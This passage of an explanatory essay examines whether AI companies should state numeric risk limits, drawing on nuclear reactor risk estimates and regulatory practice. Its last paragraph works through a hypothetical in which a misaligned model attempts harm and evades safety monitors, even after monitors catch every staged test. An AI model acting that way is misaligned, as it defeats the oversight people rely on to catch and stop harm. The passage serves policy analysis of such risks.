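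OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company plans to comply with both sets of rules. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* is still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. So far, the laws have done more to make companies write down and follow their own policies than to change the kind of limit those policies contain.

### Would a number help?

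Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated risk tolerance still decides how much risk is acceptable when it chooses its precautions, but outsiders can't examine that decision. Stating the tolerance as a number would let the public debate it and would make any later weakening obvious, such as a change from 0.1 percent to 1 percent.

Companies have a reason to avoid publishing a numerical limit. A company that set its limit on the chance of killing everyone at 1 in 10,000 would be announcing that it accepted 800,000 expected deaths. The economist Kip Viscusi found in experiments that mock jurors tended to punish a company more heavily if it had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives at stake. Lawyers may therefore be right to recommend vague language, even when it makes the risk harder to manage well.

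A better objection is that nobody can measure the risk accurately, so a company would be tempted to choose assumptions that put its estimate below the limit. NASA's managers had no legal limit to meet and still underestimated the risk of the Space Shuttle, which they put at 1 in 100,000. An auditor could check the arithmetic but would have no way to tell whether the assumptions were honest.

Nuclear power shows that a risk estimate can be useful even when it is wrong. In 1975 an American study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen put the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 a year. By 2011 five power reactors worldwide had melted down in about 14,500 reactor-years, or one per 2,900 reactor-years, although one was a Soviet design that Rasmussen had not studied. His estimate was too low by a factor of about seven. But to make the estimate, his team had to list the ways a reactor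 could fail, and they found that small leaks and human error mattered more than the giant pipe break designers had concentrated on. A small leak and a series of human errors caused the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

Nuclear regulators use simpler targets rather than trying to measure deaths from a reactor directly. One target is a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year, which they have calculated will keep the risk to the public within their goals. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI, in which companies state how much risk is too much, use that figure to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the thresholds for everyday decisions until estimates of risk improve. They think regulators should eventually set the risk limits, because regulators have more right than companies to decide what the public must bear. Most AI companies already have capability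 thresholds but haven't stated the risk limit that would justify them.

Suppose a regulator set a limit of 1 in 10,000 for a new model. A company might argue that there is a 5 percent chance that the model is dangerously misaligned, a 2 percent chance that monitoring would miss an attempt to do harm, and a 10 percent chance that an undetected attempt would end in extinction. Multiplied together, these give exactly 1 in 10,000. Auditors could check the second figure by staging harmful attempts, and about 150 in a row without a miss would support it, but the other two would remain judgements. The figures may also depend on one another, since a model clever enough to cause extinction is probably clever enough to evade the monitors. If the monitors missed every attempt by such a model, the risk would be 0.5 percent, fifty times the limit, even if they had caught every staged attempt.
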